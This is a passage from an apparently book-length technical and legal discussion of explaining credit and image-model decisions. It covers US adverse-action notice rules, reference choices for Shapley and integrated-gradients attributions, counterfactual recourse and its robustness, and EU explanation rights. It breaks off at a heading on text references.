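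However, the notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". Nair and colleagues' first applicant could therefore receive a notice listing only "length of credit history" and "number of recent inquiries". The bank would have found these reasons by comparison, but the applicant would see neither the reference nor the direction of the difference. US law thus lets lenders turn a relative explanation into an absolute one before sending it.

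A bank's reasons for a rejection must describe the factors it actually scored, which also limits how broadly it can group its predictors. "Accounts past due" seems an accurate name for a group of three measures of late payment. But if the bank grouped late payments, inquiries and credit age as "credit record", the applicant would not learn which of them mattered.

If a bank automatically declines anyone who is under age or has declared bankruptcy, the rejection notice has to give that specific factor. Other banks combine a score with an employee's judgment. The reasons must then come from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score was inconclusive and an employee made the final decision. Comparing two scores can't explain why an employee refused an application that had passed the model.

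A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in its decision to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if credit inquiries are among them. The CFPB warns that this list does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. For example, a short credit history may have lowered the applicant's score, while the lender refused the loan for another reason, such as income.

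### The two comparison groups in Regulation B

To select the reasons, a lender needs a way to decide which factors hurt the applicant most. The Federal Reserve, which was then responsible for Regulation B, described two methods in a 1982 interpretation. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the passing score (200 to 205 points in the Fed's example), or below the average for all applicants. The CFPB's commentary still includes both methods. A lender may also use any other method that produces "substantially similar" results.

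This wording suits a scorecard, which awards points separately for each factor and adds them up. Suppose a lender's scorecard has three factors and a passing score of 168, and applicants who only just pass average 170 points.

| | Payment history | Length of history | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined applicant | 60 | 40 | 30 | 130 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 80 | 45 | 45 | 170 |
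| Average of all applicants | 70 | 65 | 40 | 175 |
| Points below those who just passed | 20 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Points below all applicants | 10 | 25 | 10 | 45 |

Payment history is the main reason for the rejection when the lender compares the applicant with those who narrowly passed. When it compares the applicant with everybody, the main reason is length of credit history, which was the least important in the first comparison. A notice giving either reason would comply with the regulation, and the applicant would not know from it that the other was possible.

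The first group is better for an applicant who wants to know why the bank rejected them. Everyone in it was approved, whereas the group of all applicants includes people the bank rejected. The 40 points in the comparison are also close to the 38 by which the applicant failed. The table shows that people who just passed had almost as short a history as the applicant, so a short history can hardly be the reason for the rejection.

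The second group does have practical advantages. It is larger, so its averages are more stable, and the lender doesn't have to recalculate them whenever it moves the passing score.

For a scorecard, this calculation gives the same result as averaging baseline Shapley values over the members of the group. A scorecard only adds up points, so a factor's attribution against one member is the difference between the applicant's points and that member's points for the factor. Averaging these differences over the group gives the difference between the applicant's points and the group's average. The Federal Reserve in effect described a referential explanation with a reference distribution more than thirty years before machine learning researchers worked out the general version.

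When features interact, as debt and missed payments do in the invented loan model, the bank has no "score for debt" to compare with an average. It can instead calculate the baseline Shapley values against each member of the just-passing group and average them. Suppose the group consists of A, with 610 points, and B, with 600.

| References | Income | Debt percentage | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
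| A and B (just passed) | −15 | −55 | −35 | −105 |
| A, B, C and E (all accepted) | −47.5 | −70 | −30 | −147.5 |

Debt is the main reason in both rows, but the second reason changes from missed payments to income. C and E earn much more than the bank requires, which increases the share of the rejection attributed to income. A lender that compares applicants with everyone it has accepted may therefore send different rejection notices from one that compares them only with those who barely passed.

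It is hard to tell whether the averaged Shapley values count as "substantially similar" to the methods that the CFPB describes. Those methods need a separate score for each factor, so they give no result to compare against when the model has interactions. Averaging over the just-passing group at least keeps the same reference and gives the same answer when the model is additive. Nair and colleagues use a reference that corresponds to neither group, and they don't compare its results with those from either.

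### Changes to the US rules since 2025

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew many guidance documents, including two circulars about adverse action notices (Federal Register, 2025). Circular 2022-03 covered notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms in Regulation B. The CFPB wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that it would continue to review the documents. Lenders must still give specific reasons because the Act and the regulation require it, but they have less official guidance on how to do so with a machine learning model.

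On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published extensive changes to Regulation B itself. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes three core changes:

- The regulation no longer treats a neutral policy as discriminatory because of its effects on a protected group.
- It prohibits fewer kinds of statement that might discourage people from applying.
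- It restricts special credit programmes run by for-profit lenders.

None of these changes is to § 1002.9, the section on notices. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The CFPB's commentary still listed both comparison groups in August.

The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued the CFPB on 29 October 2026 over changes that eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B. Rouzer (2026) reported the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. A ruling on those protections would not by itself change how lenders select reasons for a notice.

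### The objection to using other consumers' data

The credit bureau Equifax favours a reference that involves no other applicants and gives every factor its best possible value. The method ranks the factors by how many points the applicant lost on each. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, call it "points below maximum" and describe it as an industry standard. Nair and colleagues consider this practice less reasonable than using a percentile.

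McBurnett and colleagues, who all work for Equifax, argue that a lender can only defend a decision if the algorithm uses nothing but the individual consumer's data. In their view, this rules out explanations that "make use of any other consumer's data". If they were right, the bank could not explain a rejection by comparing the applicant with an accepted one or with a group average.

Regulation B contradicts this as an account of US law. Both methods in the CFPB's commentary use average scores achieved by other applicants, and a lender can't calculate such an average from one person's file. Using other people's data to explain a decision is also different from using it to make one. It would be indefensible to decline someone because of a stranger's missed payments, but that doesn't mean a bank must avoid mentioning other applicants when it explains which of the person's own missed payments,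 debts or inquiries counted most.

The maximum-score method still uses some data from other consumers. Lenders fit the model to the records of thousands of earlier borrowers. McBurnett and colleagues also capped extreme values when preparing the data, and in one of their models the best value for an instalment debt ratio was such a limit, 0.13. The range of values that defines the best possible file therefore comes from a population, even though the file itself belongs to no actual consumer.

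McBurnett and colleagues also object to using average scores as references. Suppose the average score is 675 and a declined consumer has 600. The attributions must add up to −75, and some will probably be positive because the consumer does better than average on those factors. They write that it would then be difficult or impossible to tell the consumer why the lender declined the application. If the reference is instead the maximum score of 850, a suitably built model gives only negative attributions, which add up to −250.

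Positive attributions don't seem a serious obstacle, since the bank can list the largest negative ones and omit the rest. The more important problem is that the example doesn't show whether the bank would approve a score of 675. Using the average of applicants who just passed as the reference solves that problem, though it may still produce a few positive attributions. The maximum avoids them but, like customer E, is usually far above what the bank requires.

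Comparing an applicant with the maximum can change the main reason again. Suppose the scorecard's maximums are 90 for payment history, 80 for length of history and 80 for inquiries. The declined applicant has lost 30, 40 and 50 points respectively, so inquiries come first. They didn't come first in either of the two comparisons with other applicants. A lender using this method should therefore check that its results are similar to those of one of the two methods in the commentary. McBurnett and colleagues don't report such a check.

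Their case against explaining one model with another is stronger. They built a neural network with 30 attributes and fitted a simpler model with the same attributes to generate reasons in its place. The order or content of the reasons differed for 95 percent of consumers. For one consumer, the two models shared none of their top four reasons. The simpler model produces reasons for its own score, but the CFPB requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored.

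McBurnett and colleagues also give examples in which a reference led to absurd reasons because the model was not monotone. In an unconstrained network for car loans, a larger overdue amount raised the score. In a tree-based model for personal loans, the supposedly best file scored 964, yet some consumers with worse values scored higher, partly because the model rewarded loan payments that were large relative to income. They conclude that how a lender builds its model matters more than which explanation method it uses. Equifax has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a monotone network, but Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo also argue that credit models should be monotone where lenders expect them to be.

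They also report that 99.79 percent of the reasons from the unconstrained network differed in order or content from those of Equifax's network. The comparison covered the whole list for models with 56 attributes, so two attributes swapping places near the bottom would count as differences. We therefore can't tell from this figure how often the main reasons changed.

### Real reference applicants and their privacy

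*Systems and Methods for Model Explanation* (Kamkar and Ward, 2022), a patent application from the technology firm ZestFinance, describes a program that compares a declined applicant with real approved applicants. The program scores the declined applicant and one approved applicant, then divides the difference between their scores among the features. It repeats this with other approved applicants until the average is accurate enough, then turns the result into reasons for a notice. The calculation can use Shapley values, integrated gradients or other methods.

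Sampling saves time, because comparing a million records with a million references would take a trillion comparisons. Kamkar and Ward stop sampling when a statistical test indicates that more would change little, and they suggest passing cases with uncertain explanations to a person. Their main claim covers any set of approved applicants, including one full of customers like E, who are far above the threshold.

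They also claim a comparison of minority applicants with others to find which features account for the difference in scores. Lenders can use the results to look for policies that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Regulation B no longer covers these effects, but Mondaq notes that the Fair Housing Act still does for loans secured by homes.

The bank can compare applicants internally without revealing anyone's file to the applicant, but a complete referential explanation would also show the reference, which creates a privacy problem. A letter stating that A earns 45 thousand, spends 30 percent of it on debt and has missed no payments discloses A's finances. Even if the letter leaves out A's name, the applicant may recognise A if A is a neighbour or colleague.

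Attributions can reveal the same information without showing the file. If the applicant knows that each thousand of income is worth 2 points, they can work out from an income share of −10 that A earns 5 thousand more than they do. Averaging over a small group can still reveal one member's income. The average income share against A and B is −15, so their average income is 47.5 thousand. B, who earns 50 thousand, could work out from this explanation that A earns 45 thousand.

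A bank could reduce the risk by using averages over large groups, as the CFPB's methods allow, or by constructing a reference. Nair and colleagues' percentile file belongs to no particular customer. Kamkar and Ward also cover applicants with artificial values produced by a generative model, a program that learns patterns in real data and creates similar records. These options protect A better than removing the name does, but the bank has to make sure that a constructed applicant is plausible. It should also say that the reference is constructed, because an applicant would otherwise assume that such a person exists.

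### Explanations and other people's scores in EU law

The EU Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) raised the question of whether people can see how a company scored others. A phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

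CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice ruled that this entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the firm had to explain any difference between the favourable result it had sent to CK and the one that led to the refusal, which is a contrastive question about two results for the same person.

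Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. They can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has been revising the dates for high-risk systems, so the date for credit scoring may change. The article doesn't mention comparisons with other applicants.

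In CK's case, an expert appointed by the Austrian court listed what the firm should disclose, including the formula, CK's data and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the other disclosures. If people with similar data had received very different scores, she would have reason to doubt the explanation. The expert did not propose using anyone on the list as a reference for explaining the refusal.

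The Court of Justice left open whether CK could see such a list. If a company believes that the information contains other people's personal data or trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't generally deny access whenever trade secrets are at stake, as Austria's did. A bank that wants to use a real reference applicant therefore can't assume that the information will be either withheld or disclosed.

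The Court also suggested an explanation that avoids this problem. It said the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This compares the applicant's file with a copy in which some values are changed, so it doesn't have to include anyone else's data.

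## Telling the applicant what would change the decision

A comparison with an accepted applicant explains why two scores differ. The explanation that the Court suggested instead shows what would reverse the decision, which is what someone who still wants the loan needs to know. The main reason the scores differ may not help the applicant work that out.

### The largest share and the change that works

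Against reference A, missed payments have a share of −70, debt −30 and income −10. Suppose the declined applicant takes this list as advice and starts with missed payments.

| Change to the applicant's file | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments from 2 to 0 | 580 | Declined |
| Debt percentage from 40 to 30 (A's value) | 540 | Declined |
| Income from 40 to 45 (A's value) | 510 | Declined |
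| Debt percentage from 40 to 15 | 600 | Approved |
| Income from 40 to 90 | 600 | Approved |
| No missed payments and a debt percentage of 30 | 600 | Approved |

Without the missed payments, the applicant would still be 20 points short. Debt and income have smaller shares than missed payments, but a large enough change in either could secure the loan alone. Debt's share reflects only the 10-percentage-point difference between the applicant and A, and the applicant can cut debt by more than that. Missed payments can't go below zero, which is already A's value.

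The shares also don't measure the effect of any step the applicant would take. Removing the missed payments from the applicant's own file gains 80 points rather than 70, because the share of 70 averages in the payments' smaller effect on A's file.

Baseline Shapley values against A use only eight scores. Another model could produce the same eight scores and refuse everybody with a debt percentage below 20. The attributions would be identical, but cutting debt to 15 percent would get the applicant approved by only one of the two models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves more generally that the output of a complete and linear method, such as this one, can't alone settle whether raising or lowering a feature would help. If the lender's model is monotone, the direction is known, but not the size of the necessary change.

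*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes the difference as one between sufficiency and necessity. Attribution methods tend to pick out sufficient features, while a search for a change that reverses the decision picks out necessary ones. Hesslow's test showed that the missed payments are sufficient to get A refused but not necessary for the declined applicant's refusal.

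Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often the problem arises with credit data. For each refused applicant, they listed the four features with the largest attributions from SHAP, a widely used program for computing Shapley values, then tried every permitted change to each feature on its own. With a logistic regression model and the HELOC dataset of home equity credit lines, 77.3 percent of the lists contained no feature that could be changed on its own to reverse the refusal.

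The attributions account for only part of this failure. No permitted change would have helped 22.2 percent of the refused applicants, and another 36.8 percent had to change at least two features together, so even a perfect list would have failed for 59 percent. SHAP found a feature that worked for slightly more than half of the remaining 41 percent. It did worse on a smaller German credit dataset, where 74.2 percent of refused applicants could have gained approval by changing one feature, but none of the SHAP lists included such a feature.

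### Searching for the nearest approved file

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation lists some of the applicant's values and the other values that would have led to a different result if everything else had stayed the same. In the paper's example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 but would have offered them the loan if they had earned £45,000. In Miller's terms, this answers a question about a foil, because the second file is a hypothetical version of the applicant's own.

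To find the file, a computer solves

min over c, max over λ: λ (f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c)

where x is the applicant's file, c the changed file, f the model and y′ the desired score. The first term penalizes missing that score, and d penalizes moving far from the applicant's file. The computer starts from a random file and raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. Different starting points can lead to different answers, which Wachter and colleagues suggest using as a set of alternatives.

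To compute d, they recommend dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. The MAD is the median distance of people's values from the median value, so a change counts as large when it is large compared with the usual differences between people. Adding absolute changes instead of squared ones favours answers that change only a few features.

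The paper's example shows how much the choice of distance matters. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With plain squared differences, the nearest input with an average prediction had an impossible grade average of 8.4. With the recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

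In the loan model, suppose the MAD is 15 thousand for income, 10 percentage points for debt and 1 for missed payments. The nearest approved file is the one with debt cut to 15 percent, at a distance of 25/10 = 2.5, while the one with income raised to 90 thousand is at 50/15 = 3.3. If the bank's customers had more varied incomes, with a MAD of 25 thousand, the distance for income would fall to 2 and the advice would be to earn more instead. If more than half of the customers have missed no payments, the MAD for missed payments is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the bank needs another scale for that feature.

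Every file with exactly 600 points is a possible answer, including one with a single missed payment and a debt percentage of 20. The number of features an answer changes also depends on the model. In *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018) found in an early test on HELOC data that the answers changed 1.5 features on average for a model built from decision trees and 8.9 for a neural network. They also ran the search for accepted applicants, to show how much worse their files could get before they lost the approval. Reference A could lose 5 thousand of income and still be approved, but would be rejected with even one missed payment.

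### Using the changed file as a reference

A counterfactual file has a different outcome from the applicant's, so it can also serve as a reference. For example, against a file with no missed payments and a debt percentage of 30, the baseline Shapley values are −70 for missed payments and −30 for debt, which add up to the 100 points the applicant was short. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) recommends assigning such values because a bare list of changes doesn't show which matters most. The calculation is also quick because only the features that change need a share, so two changed features require just four scores.

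This reference avoids the surplus points and the irrelevant income difference in the comparison with A. However, the shares are easy to misread, because an applicant who makes only one of the two changes, even the one worth 70 points, is still refused.

Dividing the shortfall among the features is less useful when the counterfactual changes only one of them. Here debt gets the whole shortfall, which adds nothing to the advice to cut debt to 15 percent. Missed payments get zero, although without them the applicant would only have had to cut debt to 30 percent. A bank that used this reference to give its reasons for a refusal would hide a large disadvantage merely because the counterfactual left missed payments unchanged.

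SHAP-C, described in the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), combines the two calculations differently. It ranks features by Shapley value and then changes the highest-ranked ones until the decision flips. If each change replaces the applicant's value with A's, the method first removes the missed payments and then cuts debt to 30 percent. This secures approval, but changing debt alone would have been enough.

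*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) averages Shapley values over the 100 nearest cases with the other outcome. It also gives each feature a direction, which is up if those cases have a higher average value than the applicant and down if they have a lower one. With A and B as the only two references, the directions are up for income and down for debt and missed payments. Debt has the largest share, as it did for the group that just passed, and changing it alone can reverse the refusal.

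To test the method, they simulated people who changed one or more of the features an explanation ranked highest, in the directions it gave, until the model's decision flipped. They measured the size of a change by how far each value moved through the ranks of the population. On two lending datasets and one about wine, their explanations led to smaller changes more often than SHAP values computed against the training data or against everyone with the other outcome. The test somewhat favoured their method, because it used directions fitted to the individual while the others used one direction per feature for everybody, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the choice of references.

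### Features whose absence matters

A doctor may diagnose flu because a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no chills or sputum, which would have suggested pneumonia. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, use this example to introduce their contrastive explanations method. It looks for two things:

- **Pertinent positives:** the smallest part of the input that is enough, on its own, for the model to give the same result.
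- **Pertinent negatives:** the smallest addition to the input that would change the result, and whose absence is therefore necessary for it.

For a handwritten 3, the pertinent positive is a set of pixels that already looks like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5. The searches for both penalize large changes and can also penalize implausible ones, using a second network trained to reproduce realistic images.

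According to *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020), finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation. But the original method only searches for additions, which requires a value that counts as absence. Black is a natural choice for images of digits. If the background for the loan model is zero, the only useful addition is 50 thousand of income, because more debt or more missed payments would lower the score. The pertinent positive is empty, because the bank already refuses a file of zeros. If the background is the median file from an earlier section, with an income of 70 thousand, a debt percentage of 20 and no missed payments, any two of the applicant's three values are enough for a refusal. The background therefore works as a reference, and a lender has to choose it as carefully as any other.

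### Changes that a person can make

A counterfactual explanation is sometimes useless as advice. For the two Black students in Wachter and colleagues' example, the nearest file with an average prediction had a different exam score and listed the student as white. This is good evidence that the model uses race, but the students can't change their race. The narrower term "recourse" means a change that the affected person can make to get a better decision.

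Some limits on what a person can change apply to everyone. Cheon and colleagues encode these as rules, for example that nobody can change their age and that a longer account history also makes a person older. The loan applicant can't undo missed payments, though these may eventually drop out of the record. Removing unchangeable features from the list of reasons helped little in the HELOC test, where the share of SHAP lists without a single effective feature fell from 77.3 to 70.3 percent.

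Cheon and colleagues instead rank each feature by the proportion of permitted changes to it that would get the application approved. If debt can take any whole percentage from 0 to 100, 16 of the 100 possible changes work, so debt scores 16 percent. Missed payments score zero. Income scores 11 percent if it can go up to 100 thousand but 55.5 percent if it can go up to 200 thousand, so its score depends heavily on the permitted range. The ranking is good at excluding features that can't help, but less reliable for choosing between those that can.

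Other limits are personal. For example, an applicant who has to look after a child may be unable to take a second job. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) studies how to ask people for their own limits and include them in the search. It also warns against assuming that someone can change each feature independently, because the resulting advice may require more effort than necessary or fail.

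The debt percentage in the loan model, for example, depends on income. The applicant spends 16 thousand a year on debt, which is 40 percent of an income of 40 thousand. If income rises to 62 thousand and the payments stay the same, the percentage falls to 25.8, and the score is 580 + 124 − 51.6 − 51.6 = 600.8. The applicant needs to earn 22 thousand more, not the 50 thousand in the table. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the general point that a change can be enough once its effects on other features are counted, even if it seems too small when the features are treated as independent.

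Researchers calculate such effects with structural causal models, which Miller also used. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) adds up the effects of a change along every chain of causes, of any length. The equations these models need are difficult to obtain. The link between income and the debt percentage is arithmetic, but a bank would need evidence to know how moving house affects somebody's income. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out partly for this reason. That was reasonable for checking a decision, but *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites the objection that counterfactuals tell people what would have to be different without telling them how to change it.

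Applicants also read more into advice than it contains. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a bank suggests raising an account balance to $14,000. Most people would assume that $15,000 would also work, but with a complex model it might not. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99 percent of their available credit whom a tree-based model would approve at 66 percent but not at 55 percent. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approved by changing income alone only if it fell by at least 581. Before a bank gives a target, it should check that applicants who go past it would still be approved.

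### When the model changes before the applicant returns

Paying off debt can take months, and the bank may have a new model or threshold by then. If the threshold rises to 620, an applicant who has cut debt to 15 percent is refused again. The bank could have advised 10 percent to be safe, but the applicant would have had to pay off more debt. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) studies this trade-off and gives an algorithm for certain simple models that finds the least demanding advice that still works if the model changes by a limited amount.

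In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) examined who has to make the extra effort. They split each of 39 datasets in two and used a model trained on the first half to advise the people it refused. They then trained 100 models on the second half, kept those that performed about equally well, and counted how often the advice still worked. Across 7,020 runs with different methods and settings, advice that still worked more often tended to push people towards the typical profile of those with good outcomes. On most datasets, it also came with larger differences between demographic groups in the burden of refusals and demanding advice. Most of the datasets come from a general collection for fairness research, so the pattern is broad, but the size of the effect in lending remains uncertain.

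Ganesh and colleagues propose that lenders share the burden of keeping advice valid by choosing a new model under which earlier advice still works. If a piece of advice works under a random new model with probability p, the chance that it works under at least one of k independent models is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.6 and three models, this is 94 percent. But a bank can deploy only one model for everyone, and different applicants may need different ones. When Ganesh and colleagues chose, from 10 or 100 models, the one under which the most advice worked, the success rate improved most where it had been middling and hardly at all where it had been near zero. A bank could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if it changes models.

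Advice can even stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer whose model favours applicants with a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the employer advises people to be more active, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. The activity then no longer indicates skill, and the next model no longer uses it. In credit, the same might happen with recent inquiries, since an applicant can stop applying for credit for a few months without becoming more likely to repay.

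König and colleagues simulated this in five artificial settings and one based on college grades. They compared ordinary counterfactual explanations, advice that allows for effects between features, and advice designed to improve the outcome that the model predicts. After people had followed the advice, the researchers refitted the model on a mixture of old and new data. In the college setting, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 percent for the first two kinds of advice. With the third kind, the rate didn't change in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made superficial changes easier than real improvements, so the experiment shows that such advice can fail badly, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

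Even an applicant who really improves may be rejected. König and colleagues constructed a case in which a degree makes people better qualified, but the employer advises only its least independent applicants to get one. Graduates as a group then look less capable than before. If such applicants make up 20 percent of the new training data, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree.

### Reasons, changes or both

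Wachter and colleagues list three uses for an explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a better one next time. They argue that counterfactuals serve all three, but the loan example suggests dividing the work:

- If the applicant asks why the bank refused them and accepted others, the bank should give reasons and name the reference.
- If the applicant disputes a value, the bank should correct it and recalculate the score. Removing two wrongly recorded missed payments would leave this applicant at 580, so the correction alone would not secure the loan.
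- If the applicant asks how to get approved, the bank should give a change, or several if the applicant could reasonably prefer different ones.
- If the applicant doesn't say, the bank should give both reasons and a change, in separate sentences so that nobody mistakes one for the other.

The bank should suggest a change only if the applicant can make it and it would improve their ability to repay. It should also run the complete changed file through the model, including any other details the change would affect. If no such change exists, the bank should say so and still give its reasons. A letter to the declined applicant could state that missed payments account for most of the gap between their score and that of an accepted applicant who had none. It could add that, if the applicant's income stays the same and annual debt payments fall from 16 thousand to 6 thousand, the bank will approve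 a new application within the next twelve months.

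## Reference inputs for images, text and language models

A reference input is harder to choose for an image or a text than for a loan file, where every value means something to the applicant and the bank can usually find another file for comparison. An image network requires a number for every pixel, so a pixel can't be left out, and any number that replaces it is itself a colour. Removing a word leaves a different sentence, which may be ungrammatical or, if the word was "not", mean the opposite. Researchers have tried many replacements for an absent pixel or word, and each results in a different comparison.

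### Why a black reference hides black pixels

Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to a feature with the same value in the input and the reference. With an all-black reference, a black pixel therefore gets no attribution, however much the network relies on it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a killer whale. The network recognized the whale with high confidence, but the attributions did not highlight its black parts.

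A made-up network scores an image for "killer whale" using two inputs, the brightness of the white patch behind the eye and the brightness of the skin around it, each from 0 to 1. The score is 10 times the patch's brightness minus 10 times the skin's. In the photograph, the patch has a brightness of 0.9 and the skin 0, so the score is 9.

| Reference | Patch, skin | Score | Share of patch | Share of skin |
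|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| White | 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| Furthest possible values | 0, 1 | −10 | 9 | 10 |

The network detects a bright patch on dark skin, but with a black reference the skin gets no credit. Any single-colour reference has the same problem, because pixels of that colour get no credit. With a white reference, the skin gets more than 100% of the credit, and the patch counts slightly against a whale because it isn't perfectly white. The three plain references all score 0, so the network's output can't be used to choose between them.

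Izzo and colleagues noted that an all-zero reference causes the same problem for loan applicants. In a medical example from Sturmfels and colleagues, a fatal blood sugar level of 0 would get no share of the predicted risk.

### Blurred, random and averaged images

One way to give every pixel some credit is to move each one as far as possible from its value in the photograph, as in the last row of the table. But the result is a crude negative that still contains a lot of information about the photograph. In the example it scores −10, so the attributions explain how the photograph differs from an image that the model scores as strongly unlike a whale.

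A blurred copy is closer to what people mean by missing information. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes detail and keeps the rough layout. But pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so attributions tend to be larger at edges and in fine texture. The middle of a large black flank stays black in the blurred copy and again gets almost no credit.

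A reference image of random noise isn't biased towards any colour, but some of its pixels will happen to match the photograph, and those pixels get no credit. Averaging the attributions over many noise images removes most of these errors. The references can also be real images from the training data, a method known as expected gradients. This is the image version of the reference distributions that Merrick and Taly used for loans. Expected gradients needs more computation before the attributions add up to the right total, and somebody still has to choose the set of images.

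Sturmfels and colleagues compared these references on 1,000 correctly classified images but did not name a best one. They removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how quickly the network's score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a test can favour the reference it resembles. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the references did about equally well and only slightly better than random attributions.

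### FRInGe: a reference defined by the prediction

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, specify what the network should predict for the reference and leave its colours open. Their reference prediction gives every class the same probability, which is 0.1 percent each for a network with 1,000 classes. Izzo and colleagues had a similar idea when they looked for a neutral input exactly at the decision threshold. Many images could produce the same neutral prediction, so FRInGe needs a rule for reaching one of them:

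1. Take the square roots of the predicted probabilities, which places every possible prediction on the surface of a sphere. Draw the shortest route over that surface from the actual prediction to the uniform one.
2. Mark evenly spaced waypoints along the route.
3. Starting from the photograph, change the pixels slightly so that the network's prediction moves towards the next waypoint. Repeat this for each waypoint.
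4. At every step, multiply the change in each pixel by the network's sensitivity to it, and add up the results.

For example, if there are only two classes and the model predicts 90 and 10 percent, the halfway waypoint is about 72 and 28 percent. The image at the end of the path is the reference, and the attributions divide the difference between its score and the photograph's score for the explained class. A black pixel can get credit if the path changes it.

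Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe against ten other methods on six networks, using 1,001 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Their tests start from a blurred image and restore the pixels with the highest attributions first. The ordering score measures how quickly the network's confidence recovers. The magnitude score also depends on whether the confidence recovers in proportion to the attributions restored. Higher scores are better.

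| Method | Magnitude, ResNet-18 | Magnitude, Inception-v3 | Ordering, ResNet-18 | Ordering, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRInGe | 0.597 | 0.761 | 0.492 | 0.709 |
| BlurIG | 0.577 | 0.735 | 0.563 | 0.758 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.443 | 0.673 | 0.415 | 0.647 |

FRInGe had the highest average magnitude score of the eleven methods on five of the six networks. BlurIG, which follows a path of gradually blurred images, had the best ordering scores. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that the tests may favour BlurIG because the tests also use blurring. FRInGe might benefit as well, since it penalizes rough changes to the image. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe's settings on some of the test images, though not for the magnitude score.

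FRInGe is also slow. On ResNet-18, it took 55 seconds per image, compared with 2.9 for integrated gradients with 300 steps. On the larger ResNet-152, it took 319 seconds, compared with 15. A simplified version uses only two probabilities, that of the explained class and that of all other classes combined. In a test on 64 images, it was 11 times faster than the full method, but the sum of its attributions differed from the correct total by 48 percent on average, compared with 5.5 percent for the full method.

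A more basic problem is that the path may stop before the prediction is uniform, so the attributions compare the photograph with an image for which the network still clearly favors some classes. On a scale from 0 (uniform) to 6.9 (complete certainty), predictions for the final ResNet-50 images averaged 2.4. That was without a limit on the size of each step. The tuned version uses such a limit, which tends to leave the final prediction further from uniform.

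FRInGe therefore still requires a choice of reference. The user chooses a prediction, and the smoothness penalties help determine which image produces it. Without those penalties, an image can look almost the same as the photograph but get a very different prediction, so showing it to somebody would explain little. FRInGe's more promising feature may be that the target could be a tie between two classes, which would suit someone who asks why the network answered "goldfinch" rather than "canary". The tests didn't cover this use.

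### References for text

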